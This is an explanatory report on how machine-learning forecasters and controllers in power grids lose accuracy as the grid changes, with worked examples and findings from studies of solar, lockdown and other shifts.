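# Model drift and retraining of machine-learning controllers in power grids

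## What do machine-learning controllers do in a power grid, and what is model drift?

Model drift is the decline in a fixed machine-learning model's performance as conditions become less like those it was trained on. It can affect any model in long use, from fraud detection to medicine. Power grids are a demanding case because they keep changing as companies connect solar farms, batteries, data centres and new lines. A model fitted to the grid two years ago still reflects the grid as it was then.

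Grid companies use machine learning mostly to forecast, sometimes to judge whether the grid is secure, and in a few places to choose control actions. In this report, an *AI controller* is a model that chooses grid control actions or whose output feeds directly into that choice. This includes a demand-forecasting model if a dispatch program uses its forecasts to decide how much each power station should produce, because an error in the forecast then becomes an error in the dispatch.

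### What a grid operator has to keep within limits

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so supply has to match demand from moment to moment. A system operator keeps them balanced across a whole region. For example, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the Texas load and some 1,250 generating units, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

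A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. Large generators spin in step with one another, at a speed that gives 60 hertz in North America and 50 hertz in Europe. They slow down when demand exceeds supply, which lowers the frequency, and speed up when supply exceeds demand. If the frequency moves too far from its normal value, protective equipment starts to disconnect customers or generators.

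Frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place. The operator has to keep the voltage at every point within a few per cent of its nominal value, and does this largely by controlling reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields in the equipment and delivers no net energy. Lines and transformers can also carry only so much current, because current heats them and an overheated line sags or is damaged.

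Power spreads over all available paths, so when one line is lost, its flow shifts onto neighbouring lines. Operators therefore run the grid to survive any N-1 contingency, meaning the loss of any single line, generator or other element. Planning for one loss at a time is sometimes not enough. *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 windstorm that left PJM, the operator for all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, with 16 transmission outages, 10 contingencies and several constraints to satisfy together. PJM had built its tools and procedures around one contingency and one constraint. The risk of cascading outages grew so high that PJM directed a utility to cut off some demand in advance.

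These duties run on very different clocks:

| Timescale | What happens |
|---|---|
| Under a second | Relays disconnect a faulty line; the momentum of spinning machines slows any change in frequency |
| Seconds | Generators and batteries adjust their output automatically as frequency moves; voltage regulators respond |
| Seconds to minutes | A central program sends small corrections to selected plants; transformers change their tap settings |
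| Minutes to an hour | The operator recalculates how much each plant should produce |
| Hours to a week | The operator forecasts demand, wind and solar, and decides which plants to start |
| Months to years | Planners set reserve requirements and connect new lines and plants |

Relays and simple control laws handle the tasks in the top rows. Machine learning has been adopted mainly in the lower rows, where there is time to compute and usually time for a person to review the answer.

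### One turn of the control cycle

Every few seconds, sensors send voltages, flows and switch positions to the energy management system, the control centre's main software. Some readings are late or wrong, so a program called a state estimator reconciles them with a model of the network to produce a consistent picture. That picture includes the topology, meaning which lines, transformers and switches are connected at that moment.

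The operator next needs a forecast of net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, because other plants have to supply the remainder. A security assessment then checks whether the grid would survive the loss of any one important element. Software removes each of these elements in turn from the network model and calculates whether the rest would stay within limits.

In dispatch, an optimisation program searches for the cheapest set of plant outputs that meets the expected net load and respects the security limits, then sends each plant an instruction. In Texas this program, security-constrained economic dispatch, runs about every five minutes. Between runs, automatic control corrects small imbalances, and operators act when a limit is at risk. They can switch a capacitor bank to raise voltage, open or close a line, call on reserve or, as a last resort, shed load. The cycle then repeats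 with new measurements that show the effects of these actions.

In such a chain, errors in the inputs carry straight through to the outputs. ERCOT analysed anomalies in its real-time market prices and found that most came from erroneous data entering the dispatch program. Its rule-based checks were so slow that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. Drift did not cause these errors, but an outdated forecast enters the dispatch program the same way.

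### Where learned models sit in the cycle

Forecasting is the most natural use of machine learning in a power grid, since the operator has years of past inputs and outcomes to train on. ERCOT runs two machine-learning tools of its own. One forecasts how much charge the state's batteries will hold, system-wide and individually. The other forecasts the demand of large flexible loads, which are big consumers that can vary their power use. Each tool forecasts two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast averages seven kinds of model, most of them built from decision trees, and a neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather.

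ERCOT updates these forecasts every hour, which is different from updating the model that produces them. A model whose parameters haven't changed for a year can still produce a new forecast every hour from fresh inputs. Its forecasts look current whether or not the relationships it learned still hold.

A learned estimate can also set a safety margin. The Australian operator AEMO has a model called the Forecast Uncertainty Measure, which uses the weather, the time of day and year, and past data to estimate how wrong the forecasts may be. This estimate sets the reserve, the capacity kept ready to cover forecast errors and sudden losses. *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from ISON, a network of system operators, reports that the estimate overrides the traditional N-2 rule (enough reserve for two losses) when it indicates more uncertainty. If so, the model can raise the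 reserve above the level set by the rule but cannot lower it below that level. This is sensible for a model that may drift, because the conventional rule still applies if the estimate becomes too optimistic.

Machine learning is attractive for security assessment because a trained model can approximate the result of a full optimisation in a fraction of the time. ERCOT's full optimisation with security limits takes so much computing that the company has to restrict which studies it runs in real time. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for the regional reliability body Texas RE, Dziho (2026) built a small teaching example on a 180-bus distribution network (a bus is a connection point). The model sorted buses into normal and at risk of poor voltage. It classified 38 of 45 test buses correctly (84%), with 2 false alarms, and missed 5 of the 21 buses that were at risk.

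For a security tool, the five misses matter more than the overall score. Dziho also acknowledges that the data came from one static power flow, with artificial voltage thresholds and no contingencies. The labels were therefore true only of a single snapshot of one network, and the 84% score doesn't show how the model would perform after a switch was closed.

The third group consists of policies, which are learned rules that turn a measured grid state into an action. Researchers usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions in a grid simulator and receives a reward for good results, such as voltages returning to within their limits. Policies could control voltage, charge and discharge storage, and switch lines to steer power away from an overloaded path. An advisory policy only shows its proposed action to an operator, while a policy in closed-loop control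 sends its actions to the equipment without a person approving each one.

### How far each is deployed in 2026

Most of the machine-learning models that grid companies use either forecast or advise. In a talk, Dziho outlines a process for real-time use in which the model makes a prediction, an operator reviews it, and a decision follows. Dziho also describes AI as a tool, not a replacement for engineers or operators.

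Forecasting is the most widely adopted use of machine learning in power grids. In the survey behind L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, 62% of utilities use AI to forecast demand and 53% use it for predictive maintenance and asset monitoring. These figures are a consultancy's count of users and do not distinguish forecasts used for dispatch from those used only for planning.

Some of these systems are already in use. Verdict reported that Hydro-Québec put deep neural networks into production for load forecasting in October 2023, after five years of research. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, Wilden (2026) finds that AI supports demand forecasting and helps set maintenance priorities, but that outputs that are uneven or can't be audited limit wider use.

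Machine learning is less advanced in security assessment than in forecasting and reserve setting. When six system operators from Australia, Europe and the United States compared their practices in September 2024, ISON listed forecasting and reserve setting as current uses, and rapid contingency analysis and topology optimisation as potential ones. A year later, ERCOT still listed faster security studies as a possibility. The same document included reinforcement learning for voltage, storage and dispatch only in a general table of possible industry uses.

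The most advanced line-switching software in the United States is a prototype still in development. Siemens Energy leads the federally funded project with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the University of Virginia and the Orlando Utilities Commission, according to a July 2026 article in POWER magazine. The software is meant to generate safe switching options and rank them by risk, technical constraints and operator preferences. The project's first phase should produce an open-source prototype for testing against conventional power-flow methods. Human operators will review every recommendation before it is carried out.

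Other control-room tools in 2026 are also advisory. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, offers an assistant that lets staff ask plain-English questions about alarms and network data (EPRI, 2026). Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing decision support for severe weather and attacks on the grid, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

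Closed-loop learned control of a transmission grid remains rare. Verdantix's *Market Insight* reports that adoption is accelerating in forecasting, asset intelligence and planning, but is limited in real-time autonomous control because of security, regulation and operational risk. A learned voltage controller in the Chinese province of Jiangsu is one of the few to have reached a working control centre. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* gives a bolder account, in which operators already use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults, and the grid comes to run faster than people can respond. But isolating a fault is a much narrower task than managing a region's voltages. The automatic applications that RAND examined most closely were on the customer's side of the meter, where software adjusts heating and cooling in buildings or shifts demand to cheaper hours.

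Walter and colleagues describe two PJM projects that give some idea of why pilots stall. In the one more relevant here, a volunteer team built a model to forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids. It performed exceptionally well on some of the connections, and the team planned to put it into production, but PJM ended the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model. The other project, a method for planning load shedding, passed its tests, but internal discussion concluded that an operator would have to verify each plan before it went out.

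### A definition of drift

Walter and colleagues use the term "model degradation" for a decline in performance as a model's training data and assumptions become less representative of the data it now receives. Probability notation makes the idea more exact. Let *x* stand for a model's inputs and *y* for the quantity it has to get right. For a demand forecaster, *x* might hold the temperature, the hour, the day of the week and recent demand, and *y* is the demand an hour later. The joint distribution of the two splits into two factors:

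P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x)

P(x) describes how often each combination of inputs occurs. P(y | x) describes which demand follows from a given combination, and with what spread. Training selects a function that keeps the average error low under the joint distribution of the training data. Once engineers freeze that function, its average error in service is

average error = Σ P(x) e(x)

where the sum runs over all input combinations and e(x) is the expected error at one of them. That error depends on the frozen function and on P(y | x). The performance of an unchanged model can therefore worsen by two routes, and the remedies differ.

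In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecasting model errs by 1% in ordinary hours and by 5% in extreme heat, which was rare in its training data. If extreme heat makes up 2% of hours, the average error is 1.08%. If a run of hotter summers raises that share to 10%, the average error rises to 1.4%, even though people respond to each temperature exactly as before. More examples of hot hours would help this model, and its old data remain valid.

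In concept drift, P(y | x) itself changes, so the same input now calls for a different output. The COVID-19 restrictions are a clear example from power grids. Between March and May 2020, weekday peak load in PJM's territory fell by 10.4% on average. A forecaster using only weather and calendar data would have received much the same inputs for a mild Tuesday in April as in earlier years, but demand was lower. Training it on more data from before the restrictions would not have helped, because those data reflected the old relation between inputs and demand.

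Distribution shift means any difference between training conditions and present ones, so it covers both cases. It doesn't always cause model drift. For example, if hot hours became rarer, the forecaster in the invented example would become more accurate.

Whether a change counts as concept drift or covariate shift can depend on the model's inputs. In a town where households keep adding rooftop solar panels, the same sunny noon produces less and less net load. For a model that forecasts net load without an input for installed solar capacity, this is concept drift. Adding capacity as an input turns much of the same change into covariate shift, because capacity rises into a range that the training data never covered. Well-chosen inputs can turn a change in the relation between inputs and output into a change the model at least has a chance of following.

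The same scheme applies to controllers if *x* is the measured grid state and *y* is the action that would keep the grid within limits. A new line can change how strongly a capacitor bank affects a nearby voltage, so that the same readings require different switching. Unlike most forecasting models, controllers also affect which states they encounter next. When concept drift causes a controller to make errors, its actions can push the grid into states that were rare in its training data, which adds covariate shift.

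### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

The survey *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes abrupt shifts from gradual ones and collects several measures of them. Magnitude is the distance between the distributions at two dates, under a chosen distance measure. Duration is the time the change takes. Path length is the sum of the distances between the distributions at successive moments during the change.

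Some changes are sudden, such as the 2020 restrictions or the connection of a new line. PJM experienced a smaller sudden change in its market for financial transmission rights, which are contracts that hedge the cost of congestion. Fundamental changes in the market's data made a set of anomaly-detection dashboards inaccurate or unusable, and the company lacked the staff to keep revising the model behind them. The growth of rooftop solar is the standard example of gradual change. No single week looks alarming, and Walter and colleagues note that it is hard to find the tipping point at which an operator should switch to a backup system or retrain.

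Recurring change, such as that of weekends, holidays and seasons, returns to where it started. Over a year the distribution of grid conditions changes a lot, so the path length is large, but the magnitude of the change from one January to the next may be close to zero. An ordinary winter need not count as drift if the model's training data include winters and its inputs let it tell winter from summer, because January conditions were already part of its P(x). The model's error may rise every January and fall every April even if the model has not deteriorated, so a fair check compares this January's error with last January's rather than with December's.

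The exemption does not cover a forecaster trained only on data from May to October, which meets covariate shift in its first winter. Missing inputs can do similar harm. Dziho built a second teaching model, an hourly forecaster for the Texas load, with no weather, holiday or seasonal inputs, so it has to infer the season from recent demand. Its average error on 2023 and 2024 data is a respectable 480 megawatts, on a system that peaks at 70,000 to 85,000, but this gives little assurance about an unusual cold spell. The relation between temperature and demand in January can also differ from that in the training set, for example after many households have bought heat pumps.

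A single bad day is even weaker evidence of drift. During a heatwave on 22 May 2024, the older of Hydro-Québec's two legacy forecasting models predicted the usual fall in load, which did not happen, and an operator had to step in. The error may have been due to drift, or the day may have been a rare one that the model would have got wrong in any year. Finding out which would require checking the model's errors on comparable days before and after.

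## Which changes in the grid make a trained model wrong, and by how much?

Many of the changes that make a grid model outdated are planned. Households buy solar panels, utilities open new lines and regulators approve tariffs. The grid operator knows the exact date of some changes, but others happen behind customers' meters, and the operator may notice those only as its forecast errors grow.

Forecasters have measured in some detail how much rooftop solar and the 2020 lockdowns increased forecast errors. For the other causes, the mechanism is fairly clear, but the size of the error is mostly estimated from arithmetic and expert judgement.

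| Change | Usual speed | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Rooftop solar | Months to years | Net load for a given hour and weather, in daylight |
| Data centres and other large loads | Sudden steps | Demand at every hour, and its response to prices |
| Electric vehicles | Years | Demand in the evening and overnight |
| Heat pumps | Years | How steeply demand rises in cold weather |
| Batteries | Months to years | The link between prices and net load |
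| New tariffs | Sudden, on a known date | The timing of demand |
| Inverter-based resources | Years for the fleet, hours for the mix running | How fast frequency and voltage move after a fault |
| New lines | Sudden, on a known date | How power divides among paths, and what each control action does |

Any of these changes can be concept drift for a model without the relevant input.

### Rooftop solar behind the meter

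A house that uses 3 kW while its panels produce 2 kW draws 1 kW from the grid. *A review of behind-the-meter solar forecasting* (Erdener, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports that most utilities have only this net reading. Local utilities meter some panels, but no system passes those readings to the transmission control centre in real time. Even the installed capacity is uncertain, because some systems predate the registration rules, some owners don't know the rules or want to avoid the permit fee, and some installations differ from what the owner reported.

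Solar capacity can grow quickly. The second part of *Behind-The-Meter Solar Generation and Real-Time Load Forecasting*, a series by Itron, which built the California grid operator's load forecasts, reports that Belgium had roughly 16,000 solar installations in 2009 and about 60,000 at the end of 2010. When the clouds cleared around noon one day, the panels reached full output almost simultaneously. Within 15 minutes, one energy supplier's load fell by about 7% of its total requirements, and the forecast error rose by almost as much.

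California added far more capacity, but over a longer period. *Improving Solar and Load Forecasts by Reducing Operational Uncertainty* (Monforte, Fordham and colleagues, 2019) put the state's behind-the-meter solar at nearly 6 GW, up from 3.8 GW in the project's interim report, *Improving Short-Term Load Forecasts by Incorporating Solar PV Generation*. In 2021 the California ISO, which operates most of the state's grid, expected up to 19 GW by 2030 (Motley, *Behind-the-Meter Solar Impact to Demand and Operations*).

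Suppose customers use 20 GW at noon and have 4 GW of rooftop solar, which produces 3.2 GW under a clear sky. A model trained under these conditions forecasts a net load of 16.8 GW for a clear noon. If solar capacity then grows to 6 GW, the panels produce 4.8 GW and the true net load falls to 15.2 GW. Without retraining, the model still forecasts 16.8 GW, which is too high by 1.6 GW, or more than 10%.

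On a cloudy day the panels produce a quarter as much, so the model subtracts 0.8 GW instead of 1.2 GW, an error of 0.4 GW. At night it makes no solar error. If output over 24 hours averages 30% of its noon value and half the days are cloudy, the average error over all hours is 0.3 GW, about 1.5% of a 20 GW demand. An engineer who watched only this average could easily miss the error at noon on clear days, which is five times as large.

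Unlike that model, the one in Itron's simpler example has no input that distinguishes clear days from cloudy ones. Demand at noon is always 1,300 MW. Solar panels supply 100 MW on half the days and nothing on the others, so the measured load is either 1,200 MW or 1,300 MW. A model fitted to the average will forecast 1,250 MW every day, which is 50 MW too high on clear days and 50 MW too low on cloudy ones.

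If the panels double in capacity, the load on a sunny day falls to 1,100 MW. The old model then errs by 150 MW on sunny days and 50 MW on cloudy ones, an average of 100 MW. Retraining it on new data lowers its forecast to 1,200 MW, which is wrong by 100 MW every day. This removes the bias towards over-forecasting but leaves the average size of the error unchanged. Only a new input, such as a forecast of solar output, can reduce the average error.

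On 23 March 2017, morning cloud in California cleared faster than expected, and demand averaged 330 MW below the forecast across the daylight hours, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Real-time prices went negative. The immediate cause was a wrong weather forecast, which is not drift, but the same mistake about clouds causes a larger error in megawatts each year as solar capacity grows. Wildfire smoke can have a similar effect, and CAISO (2021) lists both smoke and cloud among the influences on the California ISO's day-ahead load errors.

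### What the Californian studies measured

Itron's first article in the series (2017) gives the most direct evidence that rooftop solar changes the relation between weather and load. It compares daily load against temperature in 2011 and in 2015–2016 for an unnamed region where behind-the-meter solar had roughly tripled. Between 20 and 25 °C, each extra degree added about 2,400 MWh to the day's load in 2011 and about 3,000 MWh in 2015–2016. At 20 °C, the spread of daily loads widened from about 4,600 MWh to 7,400 MWh, so even a perfect temperature forecast would leave more error in the load forecast than before.

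Both the centre and the width of P(y | x) change here. Solar is probably only part of the reason. Itron suspects that households also bought more air conditioners, and that some panel owners ran their existing air conditioners longer because the electricity now seemed free.

Monforte and colleagues tested what a forecaster gains by taking solar into account. The California ISO used 193 separate models for each load zone, one for daily energy and the rest for particular quarter-hours, and none had rooftop solar as an input. The team replayed the period from January 2012 to June 2015 hour by hour, giving the models only the load data available at each moment. They compared the existing forecasts with three alternatives:

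- **Error correction** keeps the existing models and adjusts the finished forecast, downwards when solar output will be above its historical average and upwards when it will be below.
- **Reconstituted loads** adds estimated solar output back to the historical load, fits the models to this larger figure, and subtracts a solar forecast at the end.
- **Direct modelling** includes estimated solar output as an input and lets the fitting procedure decide how much weight it deserves.

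In the first half of 2015, direct modelling did best up to four hours ahead, and reconstituted loads did best from 12 to 24 hours ahead. But for California as a whole, most of the improvements reduced the existing error by only single-digit percentages. The team valued them at about $2 million a year, a small sum for a grid of that size. The gains were largest in San Diego, a compact area with a lot of solar. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the old forecasts were still more accurate on average 12 to 24 hours ahead.

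The gains are probably uneven because rooftop solar accounts for only part of the variation in load. Around mid-morning, when solar's share peaks, the variability of its output equaled 22% of the variability of load in Pacific Gas & Electric's territory and 20% in San Diego's, but only 13% in Southern California Edison's. A forecaster can go longer without accounting for rooftop solar where air conditioning is the main cause of variation in load.

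The replay used observed weather and estimated solar output, so it left out two sources of error that a control room faces. Because it compared different models over the same months, it measured how much a missing input increased error in early 2015, not how one frozen model deteriorated from year to year.

Clean Power Research's *Integration of Behind-the-Meter PV Fleet Forecasts into Utility Grid System Operations* describes a federally funded trial that ran alongside the California ISO's live system. The company fed more than 200,000 individual rooftop forecasts into the ISO's software and compared the results with those of the operational forecast. The day-ahead error fell most on cloudy afternoons. A conference abstract on the same approach, *Behind-the-Meter PV Fleet Forecasting and Influence on Utility Load Forecasts*, reports improvements of up to 30% in cloudy hours and little or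 none day-ahead in the early morning. The two sets of results are compatible, since the improvement averages a few per cent over all hours but is much larger in the worst hours. After the trial, the California ISO decided to include the rooftop forecasts in its own system.

In the day-ahead models fitted by direct modelling, each megawatt of estimated solar output lowered the load by only about 0.5 MW between 8 am and noon, and by about 0.77 MW between noon and 4 pm. The worked example assumed a reduction of a full megawatt. With weights like these, its 1.6 GW error would shrink to between 0.8 and 1.2 GW.

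Physically, panels offset load one for one. Monforte and colleagues suggest that extra air conditioning hides part of the reduction, but note that the effects of hot weather and sunshine are hard to separate statistically. They also found that the spread of solar was associated with higher loads after 4:45 pm. At 7 pm, the increase was about 840 MW under the sunniest conditions, compared with 60 MW under average ones. Whatever the cause, subtracting the nameplate output of new panels from an old forecast could make the forecast too low.

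A model with an added input still needs maintenance, because someone has to keep the input current. In November 2015 the San Diego capacity in the team's detailed records was only about 60% of the registered total, so the team had to multiply it by 1.67. It then automated the correction to run whenever the state published new figures. ISO New England's *Solar Power Impact* describes a similar effort that began in 2019. The ISO's load estimates have improved, but they are still less accurate when the clouds differ from the forecast.

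### New loads, batteries and tariffs

Unlike rooftop solar, a large data centre has one owner and a known location, and it connects in large steps. If one that draws a constant 500 MW joins a grid with 20 GW of demand, a forecasting model that uses only weather and the calendar will under-forecast by 500 MW, or 2.5%, at every hour until someone refits it. A model that also uses the previous day's load will mostly correct itself within days, because that load includes the data centre.

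Flexible loads are harder to forecast. If a 500 MW data centre shuts down whenever prices spike, a model that treats its demand as constant will be accurate for most of the year but will overestimate demand by 500 MW when supply is tightest. ERCOT uses a separate forecaster for large flexible loads like this.

Electric vehicles spread over years, but a new tariff can suddenly change when they charge. If 10% of 500,000 cars with 7 kW chargers are charging at any one time in the evening, they draw 350 MW. If a new tariff then makes electricity cheap from midnight, and 40% of the cars start charging at that moment, they draw 1,400 MW. A model trained before the tariff would predict this load at the wrong hours, even though the number of cars and the energy they need over the day haven't changed. This kind of drift is easy to anticipate because the supplier knows the tariff's start date in advance.

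Heat pumps make electricity demand more sensitive to temperature, but only in cold weather. If 500,000 new heat pumps each draw another 0.1 kW for every degree the temperature drops, demand rises by 50 MW per degree. That adds 250 MW in a mild week, five degrees below the point where heating starts, and 750 MW in a cold spell 15 degrees below it, perhaps more if backup electric heaters switch on. A model can look accurate all summer while new heat pumps are being installed. Refitting it in September would hardly help, because the newest data contain almost no cold days.

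Home batteries weaken the link between the weather and net load because their output also depends on prices or their owners' settings. For its forecasts, the California Energy Commission assumes a typical home battery of 5 kW and 13.5 kWh (Wilson, 2025, *Hourly Behind-The-Meter Distributed Generation Forecast Results*). It also assumes that batteries discharge at most 25% of their capacity per hour in summer and 15% in winter, and keep a quarter of their charge in reserve for power cuts.

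For 100,000 such batteries, those caps come to about 340 MW in summer and 200 MW in winter. But if all of them switched from charging to discharging at their full 5 kW, net load would fall by 1,000 MW. Most of the difference comes from an assumption about how owners behave, and that behaviour may change when a tariff or a software setting changes.

In 2017 Itron predicted that storage, time-of-use tariffs, vehicle charging and demand response would all make load forecasts worse. Itron sells forecasting software and offered no measurements to support the prediction, but the reasoning is sound. Monforte and colleagues point out that a megawatt of solar output at noon may offset a megawatt of vehicle charging at midnight. A model that relates load only to sunshine in the same hour would then miss the effect.

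### Fewer rotating generators

The changes described so far affect how much power the grid needs. Replacing rotating generators with inverter-based resources changes how the grid responds to a failure. A spinning generator and its turbine store kinetic energy. When a power station trips, the remaining machines at first make up the missing power by releasing some of that energy.

Let *E* be the total stored energy and Δ*P* the lost power, so that *E* falls at the rate Δ*P*. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, and therefore to the square of frequency, so a 1% fall in frequency corresponds to a 2% fall in energy. This gives the swing equation for the initial rate at which frequency falls:

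df/dt = f0·ΔP/(2E)

where *f0* is the normal frequency. Suppose a 50 Hz grid loses 1 GW when its machines store 150 GW·s, which is enough energy to supply 150 GW for one second. Frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1 / (2 × 150), or 0.17 Hz per second. If solar and wind plants have displaced a third of the stored energy, leaving 100 GW·s, the same loss gives 0.25 Hz per second. At those rates, and with no other response, frequency would reach 49 Hz after six seconds in the first case and four in the second.

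For a model trained at 150 GW·s with the size of the loss as its only input, this is concept drift, because the same 1 GW loss now makes frequency fall 50% faster. A controller that learned how much battery power to release, and how soon, would act too late or too weakly. Adding *E* as an input helps, as adding installed capacity does for solar, but the model must still handle values of *E* lower than any in its training data.

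Stored energy also varies within a day. At noon on a windy, sunny day few conventional plants may be running, while in the evening many are. A grid in transition from 150 to 100 GW·s therefore reaches the low values more and more often, rather than declining smoothly. The equation also describes only the first moments after a loss. The effects after that depend on how quickly other plants and batteries respond, which for inverters is largely determined by software. A manufacturer can update that software without changing anything on the operator's map of the network.

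The evidence that changes in the grid make learned models less accurate comes from simulation. *Handling concept drift in data-oriented power grid operations* (2025) simulated power oscillations on a standard 179-bus model of the western North American grid, with patterns that changed abruptly, incrementally or gradually. It tested a clustering model, which sorts measurements into groups of similar grid states. The version that could detect the change and update itself lost less accuracy than comparable methods without a detector. The simulation does not show how quickly a model on a working grid would deteriorate.

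### New lines

A new line changes how power injections determine flows as soon as it enters service. Suppose 600 MW crosses between two areas on two identical lines, each with a limit of 500 MW. Each line carries 300 MW, but if one fails, the other is overloaded with all 600 MW. With a third identical line, each carries 200 MW, and if one fails, the remaining two carry 300 MW each. A security model trained on the two-line grid would still predict an overload after one line fails, even though the remaining lines would now be within their limits.

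The reverse case is more dangerous because the model misses a real overload. Engineers train a new model after the third line enters service, and some months later a crew takes that line out for maintenance. For the same 600 MW transfer, the model still predicts 300 MW on the surviving line after a failure, when the true figure is 600 MW. Maintenance outages are routine, so a model has to handle them as well as the occasional permanent addition to the network.

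New lines also change the effect of control actions, such as switching a capacitor bank. Operators often don't know about new rooftop solar in advance, but they do know about a new line and can simulate the change in a network model before it opens. If a controller is out of date on opening day, the cause is therefore poor planning more than poor measurement.

### The 2020 lockdowns

None of these changes provides a clean experiment, because each happens alongside others. The COVID-19 lockdowns came closer, because they altered demand within days across whole countries while the network stayed much the same. They also show how differently fixed and adaptive models behave when concept drift is sudden.

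In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) trained models on French data from 2012 to August 2019. Their fixed model was a generalized additive model, the main type that the electricity company EDF uses. It adds together learned curves, for example one for the time of year and others for temperature, and also uses the load a day and a week earlier. They fitted a separate model for each half-hour of the day.

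The first adaptive method keeps those curves but multiplies each by a coefficient that can change over time. A procedure called a Kalman filter compares every forecast with the actual load and then moves the coefficients a little in the direction that would have reduced the error:

new coefficients = old coefficients + gain × (actual load − forecast)

The gain depends on how much the forecaster expects the coefficients to vary. If they should be constant, each new day counts only as one more observation among thousands, and the model hardly moves. In the "break" version, the team allowed a large change at the start of the lockdown, so that the filter quickly gave up its old coefficients. Their average errors, in per cent of load, were:

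| Model | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April 2020 | 16 April – 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman, constant coefficients | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Kalman, varying coefficients | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman, varying, with a break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Weighted mix of forecasts | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The fixed model's error more than tripled in the first month, even though its inputs included the previous day's load. The model in the second row was updated with every new observation and still did almost as badly, because years of normal data outweighed a few weeks of lockdown. After a sudden break, new data help little unless they are given enough weight.

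The weighted mix, which gives more weight to forecasts that have recently done well, had the lowest error in both lockdown periods. One forecast in the mix treated every day as a Saturday, because French weekday demand had become similar to Saturday's. On its own, that forecast had an error of 6.09% in the first month, worse than the fixed model. It was useful in the mix because it was too low while most of the others were too high. Without it, the mix's error that month was 3.01%.

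Because Italy had locked down a week earlier, Obst and colleagues also measured how the coefficients of an Italian model had changed and applied the same changes to the French one. In the first two days, before any French lockdown data could help, this cut the root-mean-square error from about 3,000 MW to under 2,000 MW. By the second period, the model with the Italian changes was much worse than the fixed one, at 6.09% against 3.12%, because Italian demand recovered faster. All these figures use observed temperatures, so errors in daily operation would be somewhat higher. The break version also needed someone to supply the date of the break, which was easy for a lockdown but would be harder for a slow change behind the meter.

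Two of the same researchers, de Vilmarest and Goude, later won a competition to forecast post-covid electricity load (*State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition on Post-covid Day-ahead Electricity Load*, 2021). Entrants had to forecast each hour's load 16 to 40 hours ahead, from 18 January to 16 February 2021, for an undisclosed place with an average load of 1.1 GW. De Vilmarest and Goude had trained their fixed models on data up to the start of 2020.

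Almost a year after the break, a fixed linear model and a fixed generalized additive model each erred by about 23 MW, or 2% of the average load. The best single adaptive model erred by 11.2 MW and a weighted mix of 28 forecasts by 10.9 MW, so adapting cut the error by about half.

The small rise in the fixed models' error, from about 20 MW in January and February 2020, before the pandemic, seems to understate their decline. Between that winter and the next, the error of a simple model based only on recent loads fell from 27.0 MW to 14.6 MW, which suggests that the second winter was much easier to forecast. A correction based on the latest errors also reduced the fixed models' error. For a small neural network, it removed 57% of the error in 2021, which implies an uncorrected error of about 39 MW, against 21 MW before the pandemic.

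Adaptation could also increase the error. One setting, which allowed for a break in March 2020 and otherwise gave all observations equal weight, produced an error of 35.4 MW when applied to the same neural network. This was more than twice the error of the fixed network with the same correction, although a nearly identical setting had been among the best in France. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) that the team retrained daily on all available data had an error of 15.0 MW, a third more than the best adaptive model. Daily retraining therefore did not guarantee the best result, though the comparison is not quite fair because the two types of model differ.

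The competitors also increased their error by repeatedly changing their method during the month in response to the latest results. They finished with an error of 10.84 MW, but would have had 10.51 MW if they had kept their first method. They concluded that the critical difficulty in unstable periods is choosing which stretch of past data to judge a method on.

### How a controller changes its own future training data

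Outside events such as a lockdown change the data, but so does the controller itself, because engineers train its successor on a log of the grid states that its actions bring about. The log samples P_π(x), the distribution of grid states x under the policy π in service. A policy that keeps lines well below their limits will produce a log with hardly any heavily loaded lines, so the next model will have few examples of the states in which its decisions matter most.

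A model also can't always learn from the log what the controller's actions do. Suppose that every extra 100 MW of load lowers a voltage by 1%, and that each step of a capacitor bank raises it by 1%. A good controller adds one step for every extra 100 MW, so the recorded voltage stays flat. A model trained on load and voltage alone would learn that load has no effect on voltage. Adding the capacitor steps to the training data doesn't help, because load and steps always rise together, and a 2% drop per 100 MW with a 2% rise per step fits the log just as well as the true 1% values.

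After the grid changes, the voltage falls by 0.5% for every 100 MW of added load, despite the added step. The load's effect may have grown to 1.5%, in which case the controller needs one and a half steps per 100 MW. Or each step may now raise the voltage by only 0.5%, in which case it needs two. Engineers can't tell from the log which has happened. They could find out by varying the capacitor setting slightly while the load is steady, or by calculating a step's effect from a reliable network model.

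Successful warnings distort the training data in a similar way. A security model predicts an overload, an operator reroutes the power, and the overload never happens. If engineers label the case by its outcome, the next model learns that the dangerous state was safe. They can avoid this by simulating what would have happened without the intervention and labeling the case by the simulated result.

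Load shedding has the same effect on demand data, because meters record less than customers wanted. A forecaster trained on those hours would learn to predict low demand in extreme conditions. The remedy, similar to the reconstituted loads in California, is to estimate the missing demand and add it back before training.

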